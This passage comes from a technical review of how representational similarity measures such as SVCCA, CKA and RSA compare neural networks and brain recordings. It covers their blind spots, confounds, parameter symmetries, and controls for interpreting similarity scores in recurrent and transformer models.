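Ding and colleagues did not test SVCCA, but its formula implies that it would do even worse here. The remaining directions correlate perfectly with themselves, and SVCCA averages over only those directions, so the score is exactly 1 no matter how many of the smallest directions researchers delete.

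To turn this into a general test, Ding and colleagues collected sets of networks whose behaviour differed in a known way. In each set they took the best-performing network as the reference, then checked whether networks at a greater distance from it also differed more in performance. The table gives the rank correlations:

| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
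|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's layer and training seed | Judging film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Directions deleted and training seed | Judging film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed for final training only | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for both stages of training | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds for both stages of training | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

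All three measures track large differences well but do much worse on the subtle ones in the last two rows. Procrustes distance and CKA also had correlations close to zero for image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs.

The middle row, which bears on the layer check, covers 100 copies of BERT that performed about equally well on ordinary sentences. On sentences designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances were computed only from ordinary sentences, yet they partly predicted these differences in accuracy. Some differences between random seeds therefore affect how a network performs, and a measure completely insensitive to these differences would pass the layer check for the wrong reason.

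Klabunde and colleagues did include SVCCA in their benchmark. No measure won overall, and SVCCA did not stand out. CKA came first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. These are the results for two of the networks:

| Test | SVCCA, BERT | CKA, BERT | SVCCA, ResNet18 | CKA, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
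| Differences in individual outputs | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.64 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts in the training data | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Altered training inputs | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Order of layers | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

The first two rows and the last are correlations, while the others measure how well the scores separate groups of networks. On BERT, SVCCA does nearly as well as CKA except in the last test, which measures whether similarity falls as layers get further apart. On ResNet18, SVCCA is clearly worse than CKA in three tests. Neither measure is very informative about accuracy, but both give some information about which outputs two copies of BERT disagree on.

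### When the test images decide the score

The choice of inputs can make two different networks look the same. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows this for representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how far apart each pair of inputs is in each system's activity and correlates the two sets of distances. Neuroscientists often use RSA to compare artificial networks with the visual cortex.

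Dujmović and colleagues built two systems with known rules. In one, the similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between their features, and in the other it depends only on the angle between them. Suppose birds have the features (1,0), bicycles (0,1), dogs (1,0) and aeroplanes (3,0). Both systems can tell birds from bicycles, so their similarity matrices agree. Only the first can tell dogs from aeroplanes, because the features of both lie in the same direction. In the simulations, RSA gave the same two systems a high score on birds and bicycles and a low one on dogs and aeroplanes.

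Their result covers RSA, but SVCCA has a similar weakness. Suppose one network has a single unit for shape and another has a single unit for colour. The SVCCA score is 0.9 if shape and colour have a correlation of 0.9 across the test images, and 0 if they vary independently.

One remedy is to randomize the confounding feature in the test images, as the shortcut test in ReSi does. Klabunde and colleagues added marks that indicated the correct label to training images, and varied how reliable the marks were between groups of networks. They assigned the marks at random on the test images, so networks that represented the marks responded differently from networks that represented the objects. For ResNet18, CKA separated the groups perfectly and projection-weighted CCA scored 0.99, but SVCCA scored only 0.55. Researchers can only randomize confounds they know about, and doing so is much harder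 with natural photographs and brain recordings.

### The same function with a different geometry

The function a network computes doesn't determine its geometry, even with ideal inputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different geometries, or different functions with the same geometry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

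They found that a large class of weight changes leaves the output unchanged and affects the hidden layer in only three ways: rescaling a unit's activity, duplicating a unit, or adding a new one. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activity without changing the output. A new unit whose outgoing weights are zero doesn't affect the output either, but it still changes the hidden layer's geometry.

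Theiss and colleagues measured similarity with a form of RSA. In wider networks, these changes can produce a larger range of scores against any fixed reference, up to a limit that doesn't depend on what the network computes. If no test input is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed, the scores can get as close as we like to 1 or −1. For P test inputs, P(P−1)/2 − 1 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough, which is 44 extra units for 10 inputs and 4,949 for 100.

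The condition limits this result in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at most 3,073 images can satisfy the condition, but researchers often use 10,000. The score can approach 1 without this condition if the reference is another network with the same activation function, even when the two networks compute different functions. Researchers can produce such a score by adding copies of the second network's units to the first, canceling their effect on the output, and amplifying them until they dominate the similarity matrix.

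SVCCA would respond differently to these changes. Rescaling or duplicating units doesn't alter the space they span, so these changes could affect the score only through the variance cut. Adding units is more of a problem. Suppose two networks both output x₁. The first has one hidden unit, equal to x₁. The second has the same unit plus another equal to 3x₂, which its output ignores, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with equal variance. CKA between the hidden layers is 0.11, while SVCCA is 1. If the extra unit is 20x₂ instead, a 99% variance cut removes x₁ from the second network, and SVCCA drops to 0.

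These results concern which networks can exist, and training may not find them. Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the smallest weights can make a network's function determine its geometry again. For example, if a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 4, weights of 2 and 2 have the smallest sum of squares, 8, compared with 17 for weights of 1 and 4. Choosing the smallest weights therefore fixes how active the unit is. A unit that contributes nothing to the output gets weights of zero, which effectively removes it. Under certain conditions, all the smallest-weight networks that compute a given function have the same similarity matrix, whatever their width.

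This helps reconcile the theorem with the earlier experiments. Extra width allows more geometries for the same function, yet Morcos and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues both found that wider trained networks were more alike. Ordinary training seems to reach only a small part of the possible geometries, though not always the same part. Theiss and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on XOR, which has only four inputs, and found that gradient descent led to two families of solutions whose similarity matrices were almost uncorrelated.

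### Transformers

A transformer passes a fixed text through its layers once, so researchers can compare it with another model in the same way as an image classifier. They often compare the layers of a single model too. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, followed 150 short prompts through three small language models, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. For each prompt, they mostly averaged the activity over all tokens, then measured how the resulting vector changed from layer to layer, without using SVCCA or CKA.

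The path turned by an average of 0.71 to 0.83 radians per layer for prompts that involved reasoning or analogy, against 0.27 to 0.31 for simple variations in wording. Representations of ambiguous words such as "bank" moved apart when the context implied different meanings, with up to 5.6 times the separation by the last layer. These effects disappeared in untrained models. But the types of prompt also differ in vocabulary and grammar, so the difference in turning may not reflect how complex the computation is.

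Pandey and colleagues find that related prompts draw together in later layers, and describe this as consistent with attractor-like dynamics. The comparison is loose because an attractor is a property of a rule applied repeatedly, whereas these models apply each layer once and each layer has different weights. Pandey and colleagues also measure convergence as a difference between raw distances, so doubling all the activations in a layer would double the result.

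Generating text does involve a repeated rule. The model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next one from the longer text. The text so far acts as a state, and the same weights update it at every step. A static comparison normally gives two models the same text, which shows how similarly they respond to it but not what each would generate on its own. Suppose two models choose the same next token 99% of the time when they have the same text. The chance that they produce the same 100 tokens is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once their texts differ, the rows of their activation matrices no longer correspond. Ostrow and colleagues suggest DSA for generative transformers, since it doesn't need matching rows, but they did not test it on such models.

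### Training as a process over time

Training a feedforward network also applies a rule repeatedly. The learning rule turns the current weights into slightly different ones, thousands of times. SVCCA can compare the network at any two moments in training, as Raghu and colleagues did, but each score uses only those two moments and doesn't describe the rule that connects them.

Ostrow and colleagues used DSA to identify a network's learning rule. They used data from a 2020 study by Nayebi and colleagues, which recorded summary statistics of the weights and activity in large convolutional networks during training. Each network learned by one of four rules. Two were standard forms of gradient descent, and two avoid a step in backpropagation that seems implausible in a brain. Ostrow and colleagues fitted 50 operators for each rule and measured the DSA distances between all 200 operators. A linear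 classifier could then identify the rule with 88.5% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a linear classifier in the original study and 25% for guessing.

The comparison with the earlier classifier may not be fair. Ostrow and colleagues fitted each operator to a random selection of training runs that all used the same rule, which averages out some of the differences between runs. If the same run could appear in several selections, the classifier's test data may also have overlapped with its training data.

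Their second test avoids both problems because each operator came from a single network with its own random seed. The small, linear, three-layer networks were trained for 1,000 passes through the data. The four learning rules were gradient descent, Hebbian learning (which strengthens connections between units that are active together), and two versions of feedback alignment (which sends errors back through random weights). DSA put the two versions of feedback alignment close together, so Ostrow and colleagues treated them as one class. Accuracy was then 89%, compared with 50% for always answering "feedback alignment".

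Ostrow and colleagues hope to apply this to animals by comparing networks trained on a task under different rules with recordings made while an animal learns the same task. Getting enough data could be difficult. Their first test used a lag of 4, but the second used 100 delays, each a full pass through the training data. If each recording session gave one point on the animal's learning curve, a fit with 100 delays would need more than 100 sessions.

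## Which questions about recurrent networks can a static comparison answer?

A static comparison can answer a question about a recurrent network if the answer depends only on which states the network reaches, not on how it gets from one to the next. Examples include whether a layer is still changing during training and what a circuit could read from the network's activity at a chosen moment. In each case, the meaning of the similarity score depends on what each row of the activation matrix represents.

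### Has a layer stopped changing?

Morcos and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict text from Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. They used projection-weighted CCA to compare each layer at the end of training with the same layer at many earlier points. On both datasets, the lower layers approached their final form before the upper ones. A deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2 showed the same order.

Each row of the activation matrices should be one position in a fixed text. The earlier and later versions of the network have received the same words up to that position, so the score measures whether training has changed the state that follows them. Measuring this doesn't require knowing how the network gets from one state to the next. That knowledge did matter when Morcos and colleagues compared states at different steps of a sequence, because a network that loses earlier information could score as high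 as one that retains it.

A high score means that the layer has stopped changing, apart from linear changes. For example, the score would still be 1 if all the layer's activations doubled late in training. Because each unit remains the same unit throughout training, researchers can also compare the activations directly. Morcos and colleagues did this with cosine and Euclidean distance and found the same order, but less clearly.

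A low score is harder to interpret because SVCCA's plain average includes directions that keep changing but hardly matter, as it does with the image networks. For the deeper LSTM, switching from a weighted average to a plain one noticeably changed the result.

The order in which layers settle also depends on how similar each layer is to its final form before training. If a lower layer's similarity rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while an upper layer's rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the lower layer has the higher score but has covered only half of its distance to 1, compared with 71% for the upper layer. Plotting each layer's progress from its untrained score would distinguish the similarity it gained in training from the similarity it already had.

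Even then, the upper layer might settle later only because its input keeps changing. Freezing the lower layers partway through training would test whether they had already learned what they needed. Freezing worked for image networks, but Morcos and colleagues left open whether it would work for recurrent ones.

### What could a linear readout recover?

To learn what a later circuit could read at a particular moment, researchers should use one row per trial, all from the same time step, such as the last step of a memory delay. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CCA and CKA then measure how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree.

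Let z be a target, meaning a list of the n values that a readout should produce, one per row. For a network with activity X, Harvey and colleagues choose the readout weights w that maximise

zᵀXw/n − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term increases as the readout more closely matches the target, and the matrix G determines how the readout is penalized. The best weights are w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/n. We find the second network's weights v in the same way, then measure the agreement between the two readouts, Xw and Yv, as (Xw)ᵀ(Yv).

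Harvey and colleagues average this agreement over random targets whose values in different rows are uncorrelated, and rescale it so that comparing a network with itself gives perfect agreement. If G is the covariance matrix of the activity, it penalizes strong readout activity, and the result for networks of equal size is the average squared canonical correlation. If G is a multiple of the identity matrix, it penalizes large weights, and the result is CKA. CKA therefore depends more on strong signals, which a circuit can read with small weights.

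The two angle-tracking networks from earlier, with correlations of 1, 1, 0 and 0, have an average squared correlation of 0.5. Linear readouts of both networks can produce cos a, but only the first network's can produce cos 2a. SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, so its score doesn't determine the average squared correlation exactly. With a score of 0.6, that average could be anywhere from 0.36, if every correlation is 0.6, to 0.6, if each is either 1 or 0.

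If all the correlations are 1 and both networks have the same number of directions, a linear readout can recover exactly the same targets from either network. A low score means a readout can recover some targets better from one network than from the other, but those targets may not matter for the task. If the rows are consecutive time steps, most random targets change abruptly between steps, unlike the stored bits and running totals that recurrent networks usually have to produce. Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for correlated targets, so researchers could average over slowly changing ones. But if they included only the outputs the task requires, any two successful networks would agree, and the score would add nothing to a comparison of behaviour.

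Procrustes distance is stricter. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised responses is small, the average difference between readouts must also be small. However, networks that differ in many dimensions at once can have a large Procrustes distance even when their readouts differ little on average.

A low score also doesn't mean the information is missing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that similarity depends on how capable the decoder is. A nonlinear decoder could recover cos 2a from either angle-tracking network, since both encode the angle.

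Almudévar and Ortega also explain why a comparison should run in both directions. They study stitching, which maps one network's states into another's and feeds the result to the second network's output stage. Suppose one network stores three bits and another stores two of them. Stitching the first into the second works perfectly, but in the other direction the third bit is right only half the time, so average accuracy falls to 83%. SVCCA can miss this difference because it divides by the smaller number of directions. Almudévar and Ortega's score takes the lower of the two results, each relative to the receiving network's normal accuracy.

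### Do two networks encode a stimulus alike?

Each row should contain a network's hidden state in response to one stimulus, recorded at the same delay after the stimulus begins. The hidden state also depends on what came before, so researchers should reset both networks to their usual starting state before each stimulus, or average over many histories. A high score means that a linear transformation can approximately map one network's responses to these stimuli at that delay onto the other's. If the score is low, the responses might still contain the same information in a nonlinear form.

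SVCCA needs many different stimuli. Suppose the rows of each data matrix are the eight settled memory states of a flip-flop network. Eight points span at most seven dimensions after centering. If they span all seven in both networks, and the variance threshold keeps all seven, SVCCA gives a score of 1 however the memories are arranged. Recording each memory for thousands of steps doesn't help, because it adds no new points. CKA and Procrustes distance can still distinguish memories that form a regular cube from memories that form a distorted one, since both measures depend on the distances between memories.

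### Recurrent models and the motor cortex

The best-known comparison of this kind between a network and a brain predates SVCCA. In *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution* (2015), Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of two monkeys making 27 different reaches. They trained recurrent networks of 300 units to reproduce the activity of the monkeys' arm muscles. They did not train the networks to match the neurons' activity, though some of the networks' inputs came from neural activity recorded before each reach.

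For each monkey, Sussillo and colleagues trained one network with penalties that favoured small weights, moderate activity and simple dynamics, and one without them. The two networks reproduced the muscle activity equally well. To compare the networks with the neurons, the researchers reduced each set of activity to ten dimensions and averaged the ten canonical correlations. This is SVCCA with a fixed number of dimensions instead of a variance threshold. Each row of the data was a time point in the average of many repetitions of a reach.

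For one monkey, the penalised network scored 0.74. The unpenalised network, an untrained network and two models whose units simply encoded movement variables, such as hand velocity, scored between 0.49 and 0.59. A network could therefore score about 0.5 without any training, and 0.74 is only about halfway from there to a perfect match.

A second experiment followed a network during training, as its average correlation with the neurons rose from 0.50 to 0.67. Most of the improvement in muscle activity came early, and the error grew slightly in the second half of training, but the similarity to the neurons kept rising as the penalties simplified the network. A network trained without penalties reached only 0.53. This is good evidence that simpler solutions resemble the motor cortex more closely, because better performance can't explain the later rise.

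The correlations couldn't show how the motor cortex produces these patterns, so Sussillo and colleagues analysed the dynamics separately. A purely rotational linear rule explained 60% of the change in activity over time in the recordings, 61% in the penalised network and 35% in the unpenalised one. The main rotations had frequencies of 2.1, 1.3 and 0.9 Hz in the recordings and 2.4, 1.6 and 0.9 Hz in the penalised network. In the penalised network, the activity for all the reaches rotated around a single fixed point, while the unpenalised network had a very large number of approximate fixed points.

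Finding fixed points requires the network's equations, which nobody has for the monkeys. The rotations were fitted to averaged activity, and the residuals in the prefrontal cortex showed that inputs from other areas can drive rotation in an average. Sussillo and colleagues therefore leave open how much of the recurrent circuit lies outside the motor cortex, including in feedback from the body. *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* later found a similar match in monkeys performing a cycling task at different speeds. Their neural trajectories were organised like those of trained networks, not like muscle activity.

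### Does architecture leave a mark?

A single SVCCA score can't show whether architecture affects the geometry of a network's states, because two networks with the same architecture can also differ. Researchers need to train each architecture from several seeds and compare the networks on the same input sequences, with every time step as a row in the data matrices. If pairs with the same architecture consistently score higher than pairs with different architectures, architecture affects the geometry, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues found. If the two sets of scores overlap completely, any effect is too small for SVCCA to detect or lies in directions that the variance cutoff removed. Neither result shows whether the architectures lead to different dynamics.

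### Static and dynamical measures on the same data

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* compares groups of about 100 neurons with the full population they came from, using recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. It applies four static measures and four that take account of time, including DSA. Some groups covered the full range of response types, while others came from a few clusters of similar neurons. Nearly all the measures gave scores close to the maximum for both kinds of group. The exception was a classifier that labels each response by its nearest neighbours. Its accuracy in one visual area fell from 0.80 to 0.20 for the clustered groups.

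The paper treats these high scores as a blind spot because the measures ignore how responses are distributed among neurons. That limits their use for studying the roles of individual neurons. But for questions about readout, the high scores seem right, since a small group can contain most of what a linear circuit could recover from the whole population. DSA should also give high scores, because delay embedding can often reconstruct a system's state from part of it. Agreement with DSA wouldn't show that static measures can detect differences in dynamics, since each group was part of the population it was compared with.

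The two kinds of measure also agreed on Qian and Pehlevan's penalised networks, whose mechanisms did differ, but that doesn't show how often the measures would agree after ordinary training.

In Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's comparison of recurrent networks with state-space models, both kinds of measure were sensitive to architecture, but they gave different results about which trained and untrained models were alike. A researcher's conclusion about which training runs produced similar networks would therefore have depended on the measure used.

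### Controls and the errors they catch

An untrained network with the same design and inputs provides a baseline for similarity that doesn't come from learning the task. In the motor cortex study, this baseline showed that a correlation of 0.5 could arise without training.

A different mistake is to treat an accident of one training run as a property of the design, and training with a second seed can reveal it. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, the units that produced a slow rhythm stayed relatively independent of the other units across training runs, but other parts of the internal structure varied.

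Held-out inputs show whether a match extends beyond the data that produced it. When Morcos and colleagues trained image networks on random labels, their outputs were almost identical on the training images. On new images, only networks trained on the correct labels still had similar outputs. For a flip-flop network, useful held-out inputs would include sequences with longer gaps between pulses. Researchers can also find the canonical weights on half of the sequences and calculate the correlations on the other half to detect weights that fit chance patterns.

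Pairing different sequences, the baseline suggested earlier for slowly drifting states, also detects similarity that comes from trial timing. In a reaching task, every trial has preparation followed by movement, so even two unrelated reaches can produce correlated activity.

A standard significance test is not a safe substitute. Morcos and colleagues describe Bartlett's test, which estimates how many canonical correlations are larger than chance would produce. The test assumes independent samples, and its statistic grows roughly in proportion to their number, so the statistic would be about 100 times too large for the two slowly changing units in the earlier example.

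Comparisons of brain recordings also need a baseline for how much two samples of the same activity differ. *NeuroLens* (2026), which compares neural activity across days, gets this baseline by splitting one day's trials into two random halves and measuring the dissimilarity between them. Dissimilarity across days indicates a change in activity only if it is clearly larger than the baseline. The baseline may be slightly too high, because each half has fewer trials and therefore noisier averages.

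The most serious error is to infer from similar states that two networks share an update rule, and perturbing the state exposes it. The other controls can make a similarity score more trustworthy, but they don't show how either network would respond to a perturbation.

### Two flip-flop networks with a score of 0.6

Suppose two networks both solve the three-bit flip-flop task and have an SVCCA score of 0.6. The individual correlations are the first thing to check. Both networks produce the same three outputs, so three of the correlations should be close to 1. If each network has five retained directions, the correlations might be 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. With ten directions, the other seven would have to average 0.43.

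If no correlation is close to 1, either the rows don't correspond or the variance cut has removed some of the outputs. Trying to read the three bits from the retained directions of each network would distinguish these problems. Otherwise, the low score comes from the remaining directions, and several explanations are possible:

| Possible explanation | Further measurement | Result that would support it |
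|---|---|---|
| The remaining correlations are chance | Pair different sequences | Correlations about as high as the remaining ones |
| The design affects the geometry | Train more seeds of both designs | Higher scores within each design than between them |
| The networks encode the same information differently | Fit nonlinear maps in both directions and test them on new sequences | Accurate predictions both ways |
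| Some activity is irrelevant to the task | Push the state along the unmatched directions | Outputs stay correct, even after long gaps and new pulses |
| The networks use different dynamics | Compare fixed points, recovery from perturbations and behaviour over long gaps | Consistent differences in what follows the same disturbance |

More than one explanation can be true. Suppose the bits b₁, b₂ and b₃ are each 1 or −1, all eight memories occur equally often, and nearly all the recorded states are settled. Both networks represent the three bits. The first also represents the products b₁b₂ and b₁b₃, while the second also represents b₂b₃ and b₁b₂b₃. All these quantities are uncorrelated, so the canonical correlations are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.6.

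Both networks contain the same information, because the three bits determine all the products. Nonlinear maps would therefore predict each network's settled states perfectly from the other's. However, a linear readout could be used to determine whether bits 1 and 2 have the same sign (b₁b₂ = 1) from the first network but not from the second.

The two networks might nevertheless switch between memories in the same way. To test this, researchers could use the nonlinear map to convert a state of the first network into a state of the second, then run both on the same new pulses, including weak ones that leave the first network close to the boundary between two memories. If the second network repeatedly settles into a different memory from the first, either the networks switch differently or the map is inaccurate near the boundary. Refitting the map with more states from that region would help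 to tell which. If the networks still settle into different memories, researchers can measure how strong a pulse each one needs to flip the same bit, which doesn't require a map.
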